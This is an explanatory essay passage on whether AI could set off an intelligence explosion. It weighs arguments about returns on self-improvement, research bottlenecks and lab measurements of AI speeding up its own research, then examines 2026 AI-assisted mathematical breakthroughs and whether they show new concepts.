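In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used differences in human intelligence as evidence that greater intelligence brings small returns. He argued that if the brain were the main limit on problem-solving, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He quoted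 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples to the claim about unsolvable problems.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that people differ very little. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each of them. Only about one person in 1,000 inherits all ten, and that person's children usually lose the combination, so natural selection has little chance to favour it. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to nearly everybody. Einstein's brain had much the same machinery as anyone else's, and it was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster. On this argument, we can't judge what a much greater intelligence could discover by comparing Einstein with other people, just as nobody could have predicted from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon.

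This makes the human range a poor guide to the limits, but it doesn't show how far beyond that range they lie. Yudkowsky's best example of a machine exceeding the human range is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed every human player. In Go, as in chess, a learner finds out who won. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who agreed on their moves in an online forum. That suggests adding more people is a poor substitute for greater ability, at least when they can communicate only by typing.

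### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

For an AI that improves itself, the important quantity is how much it gains by using its intelligence to build more intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates it with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

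He describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains log₁₀ 1,000, or 3 units, so it can put in 1,003 next time. Its gain then rises only to 3.0013 units, and further rounds add almost nothing. In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI raises the growth rate gradually. In an intelligence explosion, *k* is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest at once.

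The speed of reinvestment matters as much as its size. The first man-made nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Delays would likewise slow an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement, but not one that could improve by rewriting its own software.

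Yudkowsky expects high returns partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence had apparently not become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection, in which brains did not design better brains. He also allows that an AI might be useless at redesigning itself until it was about as good as a human computer scientist, just as mice would presumably do no better than chance at redesigning mice.

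Yudkowsky argues that unknown unknowns should raise our estimate of what a superior intelligence can do, because it looks for the good surprises and ignores the bad ones. Kruel drew the opposite lesson, expecting unknown unknowns to lie ever farther apart. Suppose every unexplored opportunity is equally likely to gain or lose ten units. The average return is zero, but an agent that can test three opportunities before investing will find at least one winner seven times out of eight.

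However, the agent still has to come across three opportunities to test, and Kruel doubted that it would. Yudkowsky's point is about what happens after a searcher finds something. Yudkowsky himself is uneasy about the argument because it seems impossible to defeat, and he says it adds little to what he already believed.

A commenter called antigonus stated the problem more precisely in the thread under lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the time that an intelligence of level *x* needs to design one of level *y*. A cleverer designer will presumably reach any fixed *y* sooner. But an explosion requires *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) to fall as *x* rises, so that each generation designs the next faster than the previous generation designed it. The commenter complained that people often confuse the two claims.

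In the table below, each level is 50% harder to design than the last, and each generation of designers is 20% more productive.

| Level of the designer | Years to design level 5 | Years to design the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each generation is better than the last at designing level 5, yet progress slows. The rates are the same as in the pessimistic case of the searchlight formula, so *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) is another way of comparing *a* with *b*.

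The value of *f*(*x*, *x* + 1) depends on the units we use to measure intelligence. IQ ranks people within a population, and nobody knows what one more point would mean for a machine. If we defined each new level as whatever a designer could achieve in a year, the value would always be one year. We can test the claim only if the levels correspond to something useful, such as the hardest problem an AI can solve or the amount of computing it needs to solve a standard one.

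### Is scientific progress linear?

The choice of unit also explains part of the dispute over whether discovery is speeding up. Chollet wrote in 2017 that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has been "measurably linear". He judged that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century, although it had far more people and better computers. He expected the same of AI, because when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

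Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science and blamed bureaucracy, but replied that world economic output has grown exponentially. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but argued in a blog post that scientific progress has accelerated because people use its results to make more of it. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which in turn help physicists. He also thought that simulating even average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate discovery.

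Neither side used a measure of discovery that the other would have to accept. Transistors per chip grew exponentially while the number of doublings grew linearly, and either could be called progress. Chollet's comparison of half-centuries in physics is a judgement about importance, and economic output measures the use of ideas as well as their discovery.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the most systematic criticism of the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas get harder to find, citing Bloom and colleagues; that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth; and that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear improvements, for example in chess and weather forecasting. An explosion would require returns that stay high over many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad thought the philosophers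 who expect one had given too little evidence for such a strong claim.

He is right about who has to supply the evidence, but the chess example again depends on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold per decade. Whether that is a small return depends on what the extra strength is good for, which in chess is only winning more games.

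Thorstad's arguments are also stronger against a sustained explosion than against a large one-off gain. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster, a little more than the square root of the increase in speed. He thereby concedes most of what Kruel said about less-than-proportional returns, but a 50-fold speedup would still fit a century of work into two years.

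### Is there a ceiling?

In March 2026 Chollet made a different argument, in posts quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much a mind gets out of the information it has, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares making a mind more intelligent to "making the ball rounder", because beyond a certain point improvements are marginal. He thinks the smartest people are close to the limit but not at it. Machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these by using tools.

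The 40-digit guessing game has a bound of this kind. When the searcher learns how many digits are right, each guess has 41 possible answers, from 0 to 40. Seven guesses can therefore produce at most 41⁷, or about 195 billion, different sequences of answers. There are 1.1 trillion possible strings, so no searcher, however intelligent, can be sure of identifying the right one from seven answers. She needs at least eight guesses to be sure, and the simple method takes about 40, so perfect intelligence can make the search at most five times shorter.

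The bound holds only while the rules of the game stay fixed. It would no longer apply to a searcher who learned that the string was a palindrome or found a more informative question to ask. Chollet's argument therefore applies best to well-defined problems. A conceptual revolution often changes which information counts as relevant, and nobody knows how close people are to the best possible performance at making such changes.

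Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, have another reason to expect a limit to the gains from more intelligence. Smith quotes their view that people are already close to the "irreducible error" in many tasks, the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

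If people are already close to the limit in forecasting geopolitical events, AI should catch up with the best human teams and then stop improving. In comparisons on the forecasting platform Metaculus up to early 2025, professional forecasters clearly beat AI systems. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the AI systems may not have been good enough yet. A steady lead for AI across several rounds of geopolitical questions would refute the prediction.

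Small errors can grow quickly, so irreducible error limits forecasting. If the error in a measurement doubles every day, an instrument 1,000 times as accurate gives only ten more days of useful forecasts, however clever the forecaster is. This limit doesn't apply to finding a better notation. Within each notation, whether Greek letters or place value, a given sum takes the same number of steps every time, so comparing them involves no randomness. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for chess, where machines far outperform people.

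Smith thinks that individual intelligence may level off but that AI would still transform productivity for other reasons. People can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could also gather know-how that nobody has written down. For example, Smith says no single employee of the German company Zeiss knows how it makes its mirrors, which are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Sensors and cameras could record what everyone in a factory does, and AI could search the recordings for possible improvements.

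Most ambitiously, he suggests that AI may find "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain. He gives language as an example, because computers learned to write fluently without anyone discovering simple rules for it. Perhaps turbulence or parts of economics are similar.

Copying is the advantage most relevant to conceptual revolutions, provided the copies don't all look in the same place. If they all accept the existing numerals, they will do many more sums without inventing a new notation. Better processes in a mirror factory are the small improvements that Kruel already thought a searcher could find. Cloud laws would be new knowledge of a kind people can't reach, but a regularity that nobody can state is very unlike place value, which became important because a child could learn it.

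### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how much copying and improving AI could add to research as a whole. They calculated that running AI models at a given level of ability was becoming about ten times cheaper each year, while the available computing power grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would increase research effort by AI 25-fold each year, compared with growth of about 4% a year in human research effort.

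MacAskill and Moorhouse's model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. One is "fishing out", where each advance leaves harder problems behind, as Bloom and colleagues found. The other is "stepping on toes", where researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress at the recent rate. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even without AI that speeds up its own improvement. They think there is roughly an even chance that self-improving software would accelerate, since estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance.

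The margin between 600 and ten million is large, but its size in practice depends on how much the copies duplicate one another's work. If the pace of research rises as the square root of effort, ten million times the effort makes research about 3,000 times faster, before allowing for harder problems. If the pace rises only as the tenth root, research becomes about five times faster. Data on human research come from fields that grew by a few per cent a year, so they are a weak guide to what happens when effort multiplies by millions.

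Their list of the century's achievements includes both conceptual advances (quantum theory, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the theory of computation) and practical ones (jet aircraft and high-yield crops). The model assumes that research effort produces both kinds, so it can't test whether Kruel is right about conceptual revolutions. If he is, the same effort might deliver a century's worth of better aircraft and crops without anything like the theory of computation.

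### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to measure how much their models speed up their own research, which is the closest anyone has come to measuring *f*(*x*, *x* + 1). In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated. The company based this partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

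DeepMind tracks progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, up from 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. The company's new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power.

At the end of November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited these advances for new models arriving faster and performing better. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change.

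The two statements are compatible. AI can contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace rises too little to show up clearly in an index. Kavukcuoglu was also discussing four models, not just Argon. But he gave no figures, and a company chief describing new products has more reason to sound optimistic than the staff who write a safety report. The October figures are better evidence, though they would not have shown a modest speed-up.

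Measurements at other companies suggest that AI progress is accelerating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The low end of that range is about the same as DeepMind's 30%, although the two estimates are based on different indices. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic did not allow the detailed analysis of bottlenecks to be published.

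OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

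A doubled pace would be hard to explain if intelligence gave only small returns in this kind of work. But AI research has clear scores and goals that are mostly stated in advance, so it is the kind of work where Kruel expected intelligence to do well. People at DeepMind still chose the research directions, which is closer to the decision Archimedes would have had to make about whether to look at his notation at all.

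### Waiting for experiments

AI can do most of the work on a project without making the whole project proportionally faster, because the steps it doesn't speed up still take as long as before. For example, AI can write most of the code, but a training run still takes weeks. Kevin Kelly made a more general version of this objection in his essay *Thinkism* (2008). He argued that no amount of thought alone would reveal how to cure cancer or prolong life, because somebody has to do experiments, and living cells grow at their own pace.

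The table shows the greatest speed-up possible when some of the time in a project goes on waiting and only the thinking gets faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| None | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

Kelly's objection is therefore very strong for a drug trial in which doctors must follow patients for five years. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, makes the related point that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow some fields, but expect researchers to avoid much of the delay by running more experiments at once, choosing them better, simulating some and reanalysing old data. They also point out that the slowest field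 doesn't set the average pace of progress, since mathematics could make a century's progress even if medicine stood still.

Choosing better experiments can shorten a search considerably. In the guessing game, a searcher who gets one answer a day takes 40 days with the simple method, while even a perfect searcher would sometimes need more than seven. Intelligence can save her a month, but she still has to wait a day for each answer. Running experiments in parallel also helps, as long as she doesn't need one result to design the next.

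Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. They can check each step of a proof by thinking, and a computer can check a formal proof even faster. An AI that thinks faster therefore also tests its mathematical ideas faster, at least until the checking takes longer than the thinking. Mathematics can still require slow searches.

Like mathematics, notation can be tested largely by thinking. An Archimedes whose thinking was sped up would have had to compare place value with Greek numerals in his head, because he could not have written fast enough to keep up. The only slow experiment would have been teaching both systems to children to see which they learned sooner. He would have needed that experiment to persuade a schoolmaster, but not to find out that place value saved him work.

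## Have AI systems found new concepts, or new answers within old ones?

Mathematicians can test most of their ideas without waiting for experiments, so if better thinking speeds up discovery anywhere, it should in mathematics. At the end of 2025, AI systems could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve some minor open problems, but nothing very hard (Alberto, 2026, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). The table lists the main results of the following year, most of which appear in the timeline in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

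| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture of 1946 |
| July | A mathematician using Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions |
| September | OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis |
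| 23 November | OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved that VP and VNP differ |
| 4 December | OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture |

The October release covered most areas of mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. Of the 372 problems in the release, the model solved 63% completely and special cases of another 27%, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI instructed the model to resolve each problem even if it was open. So the model started with a precise question and an assurance that somebody expected an answer, and Archimedes had neither for notation.

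An answer to an old question can rely on known tools, connect fields that nobody had connected, or introduce a concept that changes how people state later problems. Only the last would be a conceptual revolution, although a new connection can lead to one. We have to look at the proof to tell which kind of answer it is.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes three numbers and calculates three new ones by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years, was that such a map never sends two distant points to the same place either.

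The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a tweet, and anyone can check it with pencil and paper. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The map uses three polynomials of degree up to seven, which have only 360 coefficients to adjust, but about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must be zero for it to be constant.

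The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed. *Brute intelligence*, an essay on the result, quotes him as saying that this is just what he would expect of AI, which will find any concise counterexample that people missed because the search was tedious. But tedium can't be the whole explanation, because even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. The model must have had some way of picking out promising ones.

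According to *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, models do this with intuition learned from experience, much as mathematicians do. The essay points out that DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system, which searched through steps in a formal language, reached only silver-medal standard. A system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold a year later.

Tao's explanation of the counterexample starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, three different pairs give (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2)(*z* − 3):

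| Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|
| *z* − 1 | *z*² − 5*z* + 6 |
| *z* − 2 | *z*² − 4*z* + 3 |
| *z* − 3 | *z*² − 3*z* + 2 |

Nobody can tell from the cubic alone which pair produced it. But if we start from a known pair and change the cubic slightly, its roots move only slightly, so we can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. We can therefore undo the multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. The pairs form a five-dimensional space, so Tao adds two conditions that reduce it to three dimensions. With the right conditions, the result is, surprisingly, equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that step.

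All of this algebra is older than the conjecture, and only the combination was new. People worked out the explanation only after seeing the example, and the model may have found the example in a different way. A person also chose the problem. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

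### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose we place points on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

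This was a major problem. Noga Alon of Princeton called it arguably the best known in discrete geometry, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Alberto quotes a mathematician who saw "original ingenious" ideas in the proof.

What happened next is better evidence of originality than praise. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, people had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The mathematician Trefor Bazett, in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, identifies it as the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and products one can form from a set of numbers:

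| Set | Different sums | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 10 | 7 |

Evenly spaced numbers have few distinct sums, and numbers that keep doubling have few distinct products. The conjecture was that for any large set, either the number of sums or the number of products, or both, must be close to the square of the set's size.

The technique works on both distances in the plane and sums of numbers, so it is useful beyond a single problem. But it was people who saw the second use, and the technique changed the answers to both conjectures without changing the terms in which they are stated.

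### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked how large the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) can be for a primitive set whose members are all large. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture in his doctorate, worked on the problem for years before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it.

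Lichtman was surprised by how the proof began. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, everyone had started by translating such problems into probability, which seemed so natural that nobody questioned it. The model's proof stayed within analysis and used the von Mangoldt function Λ(*q*), which equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p* and is otherwise 0. The values of Λ(*q*) for all the divisors *q* of *n* add up to log *n*. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of habit and taste.

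Lichtman, Tao and others then developed the idea into a general method, using Markov chains, which are random processes where each step depends only on the current position. Dividing each Λ(*q*) by log *n* gives shares that add up to 1, so one can use them as the probabilities of moving from *n* to *n*/*q*:

| Move from 12 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Divide by 2 and go to 6 | 28% |
| Divide by 3 and go to 4 | 44% |
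| Divide by 4 and go to 3 | 28% |

Each number on such a path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can visit a primitive set at most once, which limits how large the set can be. The downward path was one of the human contributions. With the general method, the researchers proved another conjecture from 1966, gave a short proof of Lichtman's earlier theorem and settled a revised version of what specialists regarded as the subject's master theorem.

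Tao thought the model had inadvertently revealed a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes than anyone had made explicit, though in hindsight he could see hints of it in earlier papers. This is the clearest case so far of a machine changing how specialists approach a group of problems, but the group is small, and the von Mangoldt function and Markov chains both existed in 1935. Like the Greek astronomers who used place value only for fractions, able mathematicians had the parts for a long time but did not combine them. They already had a method that worked fairly well, so they had little reason to look for another.

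### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. It implies the best possible estimate of how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Understanding AI, Tao explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they are pretty sure that a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. If he was right, the proof is indirect evidence of one or the other.

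An earlier result is a reason for caution. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2. Ignoring smaller factors, the 7/8 bound means that an estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶ is wrong by at most about 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

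Yet they tentatively rate the proof's originality as "nothing much". The proof introduces a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by filtering out others, and makes two existing methods compatible. So an unexpected combination of mostly familiar ideas can solve a problem that everyone had failed to solve for generations. Four other papers in the October release cite the result, but a paper can use a theorem without adopting the ideas in its proof.

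The best account of the ideas in the full proof is Alpöge's letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The letter describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes ten times at every point, there are at most ten points.

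Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated roots. Differentiating a polynomial reveals whether it has a repeated root, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 12. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified "toy" setting. He guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem, where they imitated repeated roots with long chains of theta lifts. These are operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested how long the chains should be, a suggestion Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. He says Claude made dozens of contributions like this.

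On this account, the proof is mainly a new connection, made possible by some new ideas. A person chose where to look, and after that the machine contributed more. It may take a long time to learn whether any of the ideas are useful elsewhere. In late November, Understanding AI judged that the proof was too long and rough to tell. The proof originally ran to 17 million lines of computer code, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut it to 76,000 lines and that Fields medallists are starting to understand it.

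### Familiar tools in unfamiliar places

Mathematicians who read the October papers found some of their own ideas in them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of replacing a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and repeated the common view that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks that they keep reusing.

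Another solution answered an old question without a step that was usually thought necessary. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model proved that no such algorithm exists for fractions either, and its proof doesn't use such a formula.

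Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up, makes the strongest claim for originality. He told Globes, in *Approaching super-intelligence*, that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used to prove that VP and VNP differ. He compared them to the "alien" moves Go players saw when DeepMind's program beat them. Shashua has a commercial interest in such claims, and the tools already existed, even if choosing them was surprising. Still, anyone who thinks machines only repeat the usual human approach has to explain such cases.

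The newest result is the hardest to classify. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers in which OpenAI's model constructs "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so any such match creates something like a crease. The spheres are new examples of an existing concept, because mathematicians have known of exotic spheres in higher dimensions since the 1950s. The papers are dated 4 December, so specialists have not had time to judge whether the construction method is new.

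### What a count of solved problems can show

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to count resolved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four, so the recent annualized rate is 16 times higher.

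The count also weakens the common objection that most of AI's successes are disproofs, which may need only one clever example. Critics could fairly say this in the summer, but among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release has almost the same share as AI's earlier results, 78 out of 372.

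However, such a list contains only problems that somebody has already stated. A list of the 100 most-discussed problems in Archimedes' time might have included squaring the circle, but not "find a positional notation". A machine that solved the whole list would have been very powerful, but it might not have invented place value, and doing so would have earned it no points.

A count can also include results of very different value. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers let their AI agents work on open problems. Many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some agents gave correct proofs of a badly translated version of the intended question. Ranking problems by attention, as djbinder does, avoids most of these issues but favours problems that are already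 famous.

The number of solved problems is still some evidence of new concepts. People used to need new concepts to solve the hardest problems, which is partly why they valued the solutions. Peter Woit makes this point in *Slopocalypse*, where he calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding, which he says is what really matters. The proxy worked because human mathematicians have limited memory and patience. A solver that can keep track of a 200-page argument may reach the same answer without the new idea a person would have needed. As such solvers become more common, a list of solved problems becomes weaker evidence of new concepts.

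### Evidence of reuse

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

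These weaknesses matter for conceptual search. A Greek clerk who tried a half-way notation for a day would not have seen its benefits, and a model that keeps its first attempt has a similar handicap. But Epoch tested public models on research about AI, where no proof checker can catch a model's mistakes. The findings are therefore stronger evidence about open-ended research than about what OpenAI's internal model can do in mathematics.

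Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, from the same month, gives an example in mathematics. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich a supply of fractional solutions it has. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and did not produce a new way of thinking about the question of whether ranks have a limit, which nobody can yet answer. Because rank provides a clear score, even Kruel expected intelligence to succeed at this kind of search.

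Many mathematicians fear that this will become the normal pattern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 28 Fields medallists and more than 8,000 colleagues signed an open letter after the Navier-Stokes result. The signatories warned that companies using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor at Quanta, says that people who struggle with a problem find tools and questions along the way, whereas AI models "just skip to the end".

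The worry is reasonable, but some of the year's results count against it. People found the sum-product disproof and the Markov chain method because a machine had supplied an answer, so an answer can open a line of inquiry as well as close one. The letter's point about questions is stronger. The Week also reports that some researchers have stopped listing conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI companies can't collect them. If AI systems could pose good problems of their own, withholding conjectures would hardly slow them down.

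Others expect new concepts to follow from the results already published. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 sets of results could do many new things with them. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that in late 2025 Tao expected AI to sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, while other experts speculated that it would invent new fields of study. Tao's forecast began to come true within months. AI has not yet founded a field, but a few months is very little time to notice one.

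### What concepts are for

The dispute is hard to settle partly because people and machines may not need the same concepts. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh argues that concepts let people fit "big arguments into our small minds" and pass them on. Whether a concept is good therefore depends partly on human memory and habits.

He compares his solution to an Olympiad problem with that of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* such that the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops changing once *n* is large enough. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, the two numbers are 3 and 2ⁿ + 1, and their greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1 as *n* increases. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1.

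Venkatesh used a standard strategy of looking at remainders after division by one prime number at a time. He could reuse school algebra because division and logarithms work with such remainders. AlphaProof used remainders after division by *ab* + 1, which is usually not prime. In effect, it dealt with all the prime factors of *ab* + 1 at once. Venkatesh finds this arithmetic mentally stressful because division doesn't always work in it, but he sees no reason why AlphaProof should tend to use primes just because people do.

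A trained number theorist can translate easily between the two solutions, so AlphaProof had not found a new concept. But the example shows that a machine may not need a concept people find indispensable. Machines that reliably do long calculations reduce the need for concepts that shorten those calculations. Venkatesh once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and says he wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have told him.

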